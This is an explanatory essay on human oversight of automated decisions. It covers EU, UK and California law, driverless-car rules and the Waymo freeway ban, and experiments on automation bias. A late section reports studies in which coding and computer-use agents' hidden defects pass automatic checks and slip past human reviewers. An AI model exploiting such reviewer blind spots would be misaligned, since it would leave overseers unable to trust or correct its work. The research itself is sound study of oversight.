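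Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said specialists had reviewed the signals before anyone lost an account, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

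Ola used personal data to calculate a fraud probability score and an earnings profile for each driver, and its software could deduct money from a driver's pay. The appeal court required Ola to disclose more about how it used such data in automated decisions. Both companies had argued that disclosure would help fraudsters and reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything.

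The rulings rightly put much of the burden of proof on the company, since a driver cannot know what happened in its review office. The court considered who the reviewers were and what they could have learned, rather than setting a minimum review time, which a reviewer could meet by leaving a file open on the screen. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities similarly require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. These requirements are close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access.

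The drivers won information about the decisions, which they could use in further claims, but the appeal court did not order the companies to reinstate the drivers.

For people who work through apps, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. Unlike Article 22, it has no exception for contracts or consent. It also entitles workers to written reasons and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires the people who oversee the automated systems to have competence, training and authority, but courts will still have to decide when clicking to approve a system's recommendation counts as a human decision.

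### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the same package that later postponed the AI Act's oversight duty. The new wording would have begun by stating when solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The second change would have had more practical effect. Today, a bank that could employ clerks to assess loan applications has difficulty showing that it needs to leave the decision to software. Under the proposal, the option of using clerks would no longer have counted against the bank. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

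The member states dropped the change in their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed on a position for the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 remains as it was in 2018.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has already made the change that the EU is debating. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

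Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". The Act does not define "meaningful", but the reference to profiling suggests that a reviewer has to contribute more when the decision is based mainly on a prediction about the person.

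The definition resembles the Amsterdam court's approach but has different consequences. An organisation may now let software take most significant decisions alone if it provides four safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The regulator described the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

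Sensitive data remain the main exception. A company may not let software take a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision both serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. The law firm Slaughter and May therefore describes two regimes, a more relaxed one for ordinary data and a more onerous one for sensitive data.

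The advantage of this approach is that a company allowed to automate decisions openly has less reason to employ someone to rubber-stamp them, and can have that person hear appeals instead. But a wrong decision takes effect before a human reviews it. Someone who has lost a job or a loan must then notice the error, understand their rights and ask for a human, and people in difficulty may be the least likely to do so.

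Article 22D lets the responsible minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying when there is or is not meaningful human involvement and which effects count as similarly significant. The minister may also add requirements to the safeguards. A regulation could say that a reviewer who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved, which would help inspectors, or that checking a small sample is enough. No such regulation appears to exist yet.

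For now, organisations have to rely on *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO published this updated guidance as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026. The law firm Wiggin reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. That could bring British practice closer to the SCHUFA ruling, which doesn't bind British courts because it came after Brexit.

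According to an article for employers published by Chambers, human involvement must be active and genuine, and the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Later review is a safeguard but doesn't count as involvement, so a dismissal is still solely automated if a manager considers it only on appeal a week later.

Many organisations may have misjudged whether their decisions count as solely automated. In an impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An employer that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will probably not have set up the four safeguards.

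### What California's SB 947 requires

California's rule is part of employment law and covers fewer decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, with three other laws on AI at work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

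The signed text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition covers any program that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people, but excludes tools such as spam filters and calculators.

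An employer that relies *primarily* on the system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

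The word "or" weakens this duty considerably. The law lists evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews only as examples of what a reviewer may use, and it also accepts the system's own data. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that a manager will need to review all three, which would be good practice, but the law doesn't require it.

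The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate how safely people drove. When another car cut in front of a van, the system penalised the van's driver, and some drivers wrongly lost bonuses. A reviewer who watched the video might notice that the other car had cut in, but one who checked only the recorded distance between the vehicles would find that the van had been too close and could honestly corroborate the error.

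When the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact, mention the right to a description of the data used, and state that the employer may not retaliate.

The law does not define "primarily". An employer who considers the software only one factor among several need not corroborate anything or send a notice. The employee may then never learn that software was involved and so have no reason to complain. But if a case reaches a court or the Labor Commissioner, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This reversal of the burden of proof is one of the law's strongest provisions, but it is carelessly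 worded. It applies once someone has shown that a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the law now covers dismissals instead of deactivation. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but an employer could argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a company dismissed 1,000 people a year after automated warnings, reviewing each case for 15 minutes would take 250 hours and cost $15,000 at $60 an hour. Ten-second reviews would cost almost nothing. If the authorities discovered 20 of the 1,000 cases and counted one violation in each, the penalties would total $10,000, and the company would save money by breaking the law. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, so the deterrent depends on how often they bring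 such cases.

### What changed after the veto of SB 7

SB 947 is Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt at such a law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. In his message, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools and to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input. He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

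The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with two versions of its successor.

| Subject | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need a human | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
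| Reviewer's task | Review the output and gather other relevant information, if any | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision with the system's data or other information |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days before a new system starts | None | None |
| Access to data | A copy covering the last 12 months | A copy covering the last 12 months | A description, on request |

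The amendments listed in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) also removed a right for workers to sue for damages themselves. Workers now depend on the Labor Commissioner, who may enforce the law but no longer has to, or on a public prosecutor.

SB 947 is still stricter than SB 7 in two ways. SB 7 required a review but didn't stop an employer from using output the reviewer had found wrong, and it didn't change the burden of proof. The loss of the independent investigation matters more than either gain, because an investigator has to look for evidence the software lacked, while someone asked to corroborate a decision starts by assuming it is right.

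### A driver dismissed in ten seconds

Suppose a transport company's software flags a driver for probable fraud after 14 trips with long detours, which the driver took because a bridge was closed. A manager sees the driver's name and "fraud: 94%", clicks "confirm" after ten seconds, and the driver loses their job.

In the EU, the company would have to show that the manager contributed to the decision. This manager saw only a number and never spoke to the driver, so after the Uber ruling a court would probably find the dismissal solely automated. Ten seconds might have been enough if the manager had studied the trips the day before. The driver could also argue, based on SCHUFA, that if managers confirm 99 of every 100 warnings, the warning itself may count as the decision.

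The company would then need an exception. It could argue that automatic dismissal is necessary for its contracts with drivers, but a manager could have discovered the closed bridge in 15 minutes, so the dismissal would probably breach Article 22. The driver could demand an explanation and claim compensation for any damage the breach caused, and the authority could fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the driver works through an app, the Platform Work Directive should also apply through national law.

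In the *UK*, the manager's click would probably not count as meaningful involvement either, but that would not make the dismissal unlawful under data protection law. The company would have to inform the driver, listen to the explanation about the bridge and have someone reconsider the case. If it did this promptly, the driver might be back at work within days, though perhaps without pay for the lost time. If it treated the manager's click as a human decision and offered no review, it would breach Article 22C.

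The result could change if the company had also used a face scan to check who was driving. Biometric data that identify a person are sensitive data, so the stricter conditions would apply if the dismissal relied even partly on the scan.

In *California*, the outcome depends first on whether the driver is an employee. An employed van driver dismissed after 1 July 2027 would have a good case, because a manager who looks only at a percentage has not corroborated it with anything. The notice would also have to state that a human had corroborated the output, which would be untrue. But the company could easily fix this by having the manager open a map of the 14 trips. The manager would see the detours and could confirm them within a minute without finding out about the bridge.

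SB 947 would not normally protect drivers for ride-hailing apps, because Proposition 22, which California voters approved in 2020, treats most of them as independent contractors. Proposition 22 does require the companies to offer an appeals process. In Europe and the UK, data protection law covers drivers whatever their contract says.

The privacy regulations that Newsom cited in his veto may fill part of this gap. They cover independent contractors, and businesses that already use automated decision technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager who clicked after ten seconds would fail that test, so the ride-hailing driver could at least request an explanation of how the software was used. SB 947 leaves these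 regulations in force, so a California company may have to meet a stricter definition of human review under its privacy rules than under the law written specifically for dismissals.

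## Driverless cars and the law where nobody is driving

California already licenses cars that have no driver, though it will soon bar employers from letting software alone dismiss a van driver. Requiring a person to approve every turn would defeat the purpose of a driverless car, so the law has to put something else in the driver's place. California rewrote its rules for these cars in April 2026. The UK passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but much of it is not yet in force.

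### Automation levels and remote staff

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives or constantly supervises. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but someone in the driver's seat must take over when alerted. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over because it can bring itself to a safe stop. It drives itself only within set conditions, such as on certain streets. A level 5 car would have no such limits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs level 4 robotaxis.

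The UK Act uses a legal test instead of levels like SAE's or Kazakhstan's. A car travels "autonomously" only if no individual controls it and no one monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car with a human on the loop, monitoring it and ready to brake, therefore falls outside the definition.

People still help many driverless cars remotely. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two jobs. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and needs a special permit and a good driving record. A *remote assistant* gives the car information, advice or a new goal, for example by telling it that it may pass a stalled lorry on the left, but the car steers itself. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop.

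An assistant typically helps when the car "encounters a situation it cannot manage", so help often depends on the software detecting a problem. The company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty, but the rule sets no minimum.

### What takes the driver's place

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* governs commercial service. The table compares it with the UK Act.

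| Subject | California | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | The manufacturer, which holds the permit | An *authorised self-driving entity* for how the car drives; a licensed operator for problems on journeys with nobody in charge |
| Where and when the car may drive | Limits such as area, road type, speed, hours and weather; the car must be unable to drive itself outside them | Locations and circumstances listed in the authorisation |
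| Safe stop | The company must describe how the car responds when it leaves its limits, and how it stops safely after a failure | The car must cope safely if a person on board ignores a request to take over; ministers can set rules for other cars |
| Data | Crash reports, and quarterly reports on mileage and immobilised cars | Whatever ministers require, plus a yearly government report on how the cars perform |
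| Suspension | Immediate for an "imminent hazard" and some other reasons; otherwise after 30 days' notice | Possible after a single traffic infraction, or on suspicion while officials investigate |

A carmaker must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service in California, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Those miles are too few to show much about crash risk. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, a car twice as dangerous would still have a two-in-three chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely largely on the company's *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and on what happens after it grants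 the permit.

In the UK, ministers may not authorise any self-driving car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government consulted on a draft until 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

### Who answers for a red light

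Since 1 July 2026, if a driverless car runs a red light in California, a police officer can issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The DMV described this in its announcement as letting police "cite" companies for moving violations, but the rule sets no fine. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data, and may eventually restrict the company's permit. A permit restriction is far more serious than an ordinary traffic fine, but one red light will seldom lead to it, so most violations will probably result only in paperwork for the company.

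Under the UK Act, a self-driving car commits a *traffic infraction* if it does something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, had a human been in control. The government can order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, which may depend on its turnover. Anyone sitting in the driver's seat while the car drives itself generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but can still be prosecuted for being drunk.

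The Act reserves prosecution mainly for deception. A company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, commits a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is 14 years if someone dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident the missing information would have warned of. Ministers can require the company to name a person who agrees to be responsible for the information. That person is also guilty if the company breaks the rule, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. This comes close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because one identifiable human has to understand the system well enough to vouch for what the company reports about it.

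Neither the infraction rules nor the driver's immunity was in force in June 2026. The official *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to implement the whole Act in 2027. Permits for driverless taxi and bus services have been available since 15 May 2026, but the civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules have not taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons. Applications for a pilot scheme opened a week after permits became available. Safety drivers in the pilot must hold a taxi or private hire licence, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. A safety driver whose car runs a red light is presumably still liable like any other driver. If nobody were on board, the government could not yet use the Act's penalties against the company, and its main means of control would be the permit.

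### Waymo's November on the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

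On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It cited an "imminent hazard" from the cars repeatedly entering active work zones, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported.

The November incursions suggested that earlier measures by Waymo and the DMV had not been enough to fix the problem. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May. Waymo paused freeway rides, filed a software recall and resumed the rides later in the year. The DMV had also imposed restrictions after incidents on 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

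The DMV's wording matches section 228.22(c) of its deployment rules, so it probably acted under that section. The section allows an immediate restriction by road type. An imminent hazard exists if someone is substantially likely to suffer a severe injury before officials can finish investigating, so the DMV did not have to wait for a crash. Waymo could request a hearing within five days, but the request would not suspend the ban. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, and the DMV has given no timetable for deciding.

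Such a restriction is much narrower than a suspension. Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Waymo kept its service on city streets and still tests on freeways, where the DMV's restriction in effect requires a human specialist at the wheel.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also voluntarily paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its only other freeway markets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

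### What people could have done from a distance

California's rules require remote assistants to be able to stop a car, but published accounts of the November incidents leave out what Waymo's staff did, if anything. They would have had little time, because a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds that someone might need to look at the video and understand it. Stopping a car in a live freeway lane may also cause a crash.

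The greater difficulty is that an assistant may not know there is a problem, because a car that does not detect a closure will not send a request for help. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in some of the spring incidents, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone properly or had given priority to avoiding other hazards.

The new rules give police some tools, but these work better on a car blocking a street than on one moving at speed. An officer near a car must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds, but a car on the freeway travels almost 900 metres in that time. Emergency officials can also send a message declaring an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The rules define an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so this power probably doesn't cover planned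 roadworks.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Potter puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, a figure that also comes from Waymo.

Waymo's researchers, who have described their method in earlier papers, count every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles driven. They calculate the rate for human drivers from police records and traffic data for the same cities, give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and add an allowance for crashes that nobody reports to the police. These adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo chose them and has an interest in the result. Outsiders can check the crashes, which companies must report to the federal road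 safety regulator. The mileage comes from Waymo, though California now requires the company to report it quarterly.

Chance cannot explain a gap of this size. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over these 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about 194. There is much less evidence on deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the expected number over this distance is only about three.

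The crash figures are compatible with the freeway ban. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025 and stopped them for part of 2026, so most of the miles presumably come from ordinary streets. A crash rate also leaves out incidents in which a car enters a construction closure and hits nobody, even though it could have hit a worker.

The analysis compares Waymo's cars with ordinary human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or speeding. The UK sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. The 82% reduction makes it plausible that Waymo's cars would meet that standard, but the analysis does not test this.

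### Can measured results replace human control?

The case for relying on results is that human control of a car is only a means to safety. If the crash figures and the assumed human crash rate are right, a law requiring human drivers would have led to almost 900 more injury crashes over those 270 million miles. It is hard to justify those crashes merely to keep a person at the wheel.

However, this argument cannot justify the first permit, because officials had to let the cars drive before there was a record to judge. A good record can also become outdated after a software update. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, but cars in a fleet share software and can repeat the same one, as when three Waymo cars entered the same closure. Someone therefore still has to watch the results and be able to withdraw the cars, which resembles what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. In November,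 the DMV needed six days to withdraw the cars.

Most other uses of AI have no record of harm comparable to driverless cars' crashes per mile. Crashes are visible, companies must report them, mileage makes them easy to compare, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. A hotel that rejects an applicant on a hiring tool's advice never learns whether that person would have been a good receptionist, and it has probably never measured how often its human recruiters were wrong. A bank cannot tell whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

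Some of these gaps are a matter of choice. A bank could let through a small random sample of the payments its software flags as fraud, count how many were genuine, and compensate customers for any losses. It could also test its clerks' judgment on the same payments. Legislators could require such measurements before allowing a system to decide alone, much as California requires test miles. The sample would have to be large enough to give a meaningful result.

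Measuring errors helps less when people disagree about what counts as one. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but two managers may reasonably disagree about whether a driver should be fired for taking long detours. Even if the software is usually accurate, the driver may also want a chance to explain to someone who can change the decision that a bridge was closed.

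## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that reviewers catch many of a system's errors and rarely overturn its correct decisions. Researchers have tested this by showing people advice that the researchers knew contained errors and counting how often people followed it.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The share of wrong decisions after review is then

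*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses and the second those the reviewer adds.

For example, suppose a bank's fraud software judges 1,000 payments and gets 50 wrong, so *e* is 5%. A clerk who catches 40% of the errors leaves 30 in place. If the clerk also overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 new errors. The bank ends up with 49 wrong decisions instead of 50. The table changes one number at a time.

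| Change | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|
| None (*e* = 5%, *d* = 40%, *f* = 2%) | 50 | 49 |
| Clerk catches 80% of errors | 50 | 29 |
| Clerk catches 20% of errors | 50 | 59 |
| Clerk overturns 0.5% of correct outputs | 50 | 35 |
| Clerk overturns 5% of correct outputs | 50 | 78 |
| System errs in 20% of cases | 200 | 136 |
| System errs in 1% of cases | 10 | 26 |

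A clerk who greatly improves an inaccurate system can make an accurate one worse. Review reduces errors only if the share of the system's errors that the clerk corrects is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the share of correct outputs that the clerk wrongly overturns, where *e* is the system's error rate. That multiple is 4 for a system that errs in 20% of cases, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. At a 1% error rate, a clerk who catches 40% of the errors will add more errors than they remove if they overturn more than about four in every 1,000 correct outputs.

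The formula counts all errors equally, but they often aren't equally bad. If the 20 errors a reviewer removes are missed cancers and the 19 new ones are unnecessary follow-up appointments, the review is well worth having.

### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

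When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, that share fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones.

In the formula, the inexperienced radiologists had a *d* of 20% and an *f* of about 20%. At these rates they would get about 38% of the 40 mammograms wrong. The very experienced radiologists would get about 29% wrong, barely better than the 30% for someone who simply copied the suggestions.

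These figures do not apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the AI was simulated, that it made errors far more often than tools in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment also did not show how well the same people would have done without advice.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance, with and without a commercial AI tool, of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer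 points per second in these images when using AI.

The readers handled the tool's false alarms better. With the tool, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had flagged, up from 21% without it. A reader can check a spot the tool has marked, but doesn't know where to look in an image without marks. Similarly, the hotel's recruiter doesn't know which of the 950 applications outside the hiring tool's top 50 to check.

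Experience seems to protect reviewers from an AI's false alarms more than from its omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

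Reviewers may notice an error and still not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for combining people and AI also comes from mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the AI helping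 them find suspicious areas.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women with or without AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this could be due to chance. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Sánchez, who notes that the trial did not measure deaths or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

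The trial shows that this arrangement works better than two radiologists alone. It does not show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, and it had no group in which the software decided by itself.

Its result is compatible with a low catch rate. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 cancers, and radiologists find 85% of the marked ones but only 39% of the others. They find about 80 in total, compared with 74 on their own, even though they miss most of the cancers the software misses. The gain comes from the software helping radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss, whereas an oversight duty relies on humans to catch the software's errors.

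### Recruiters and lenders with discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the risks the EU AI Act expects them to reduce. Most of the team works at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

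Researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose 12 times between two applicants. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. Some chose alone, some with the fair AI and some with the generic AI. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

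The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Those who chose without AI favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while the generic AI led its users to discriminate against women and Italian applicants.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its advice. Their overrides were also not selective enough to remove the discrimination.

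The study also shows that reviewers may not share the law's definition of an error. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%) because it used gender and nationality. A manager who cares only about performance would therefore count some of its discriminatory recommendations as correct. Thirteen of the professionals were interviewed later, and they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

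### Checking language models and AI agents

A wrong answer from a language model can be harder to spot than a wrong score, because it comes with fluent reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

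Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall loss. The trial had no untrained doctors to compare against, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

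With AI agents, the reviewer has to judge work done in many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed, or contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They tended to run generic checks that could not have revealed the defects, and some saw evidence of them but misread it.

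Human reviewers seem useful mainly for catching obvious errors, which software can often detect too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes from problems like this that people cannot rely on reviewing an agent's output and need to supervise the agent while it works.

Human reviewers may miss errors even when they can see each step an AI system takes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who were given a long log of the agent's actions missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. This is a problem for oversight because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

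These limits matter because companies depend heavily on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. It also cites a test in which two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, but people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability. The amount of review a system needs therefore depends on more than its accuracy, probably including whether it gives useful signs of which outputs to check.

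*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. Developers who know their own code may catch more errors than people seeing it for the first time, but they may catch fewer after months in which the agent has nearly always been right.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. The formula predicts this pattern, because as a system gets more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by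 mistake.

The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, using AI agents to find and read new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. However, in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

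Whether human review looks useful therefore depends on what it is compared with. On average, adding AI should improve results at a hospital where doctors would otherwise work alone, while adding a clerk should worsen them at a bank whose software already outperforms clerks. But results differ very widely between experiments, and fewer than a tenth of those in the newer analysis include a test of the AI alone.

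### What separates useful reviewers from useless ones

Reviewers have grounds to disagree with a system when they have information that doesn't come from it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gave a high score, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the usual reading by two radiologists alone, and the AI could not make the radiologists less careful because they had already formed a view.

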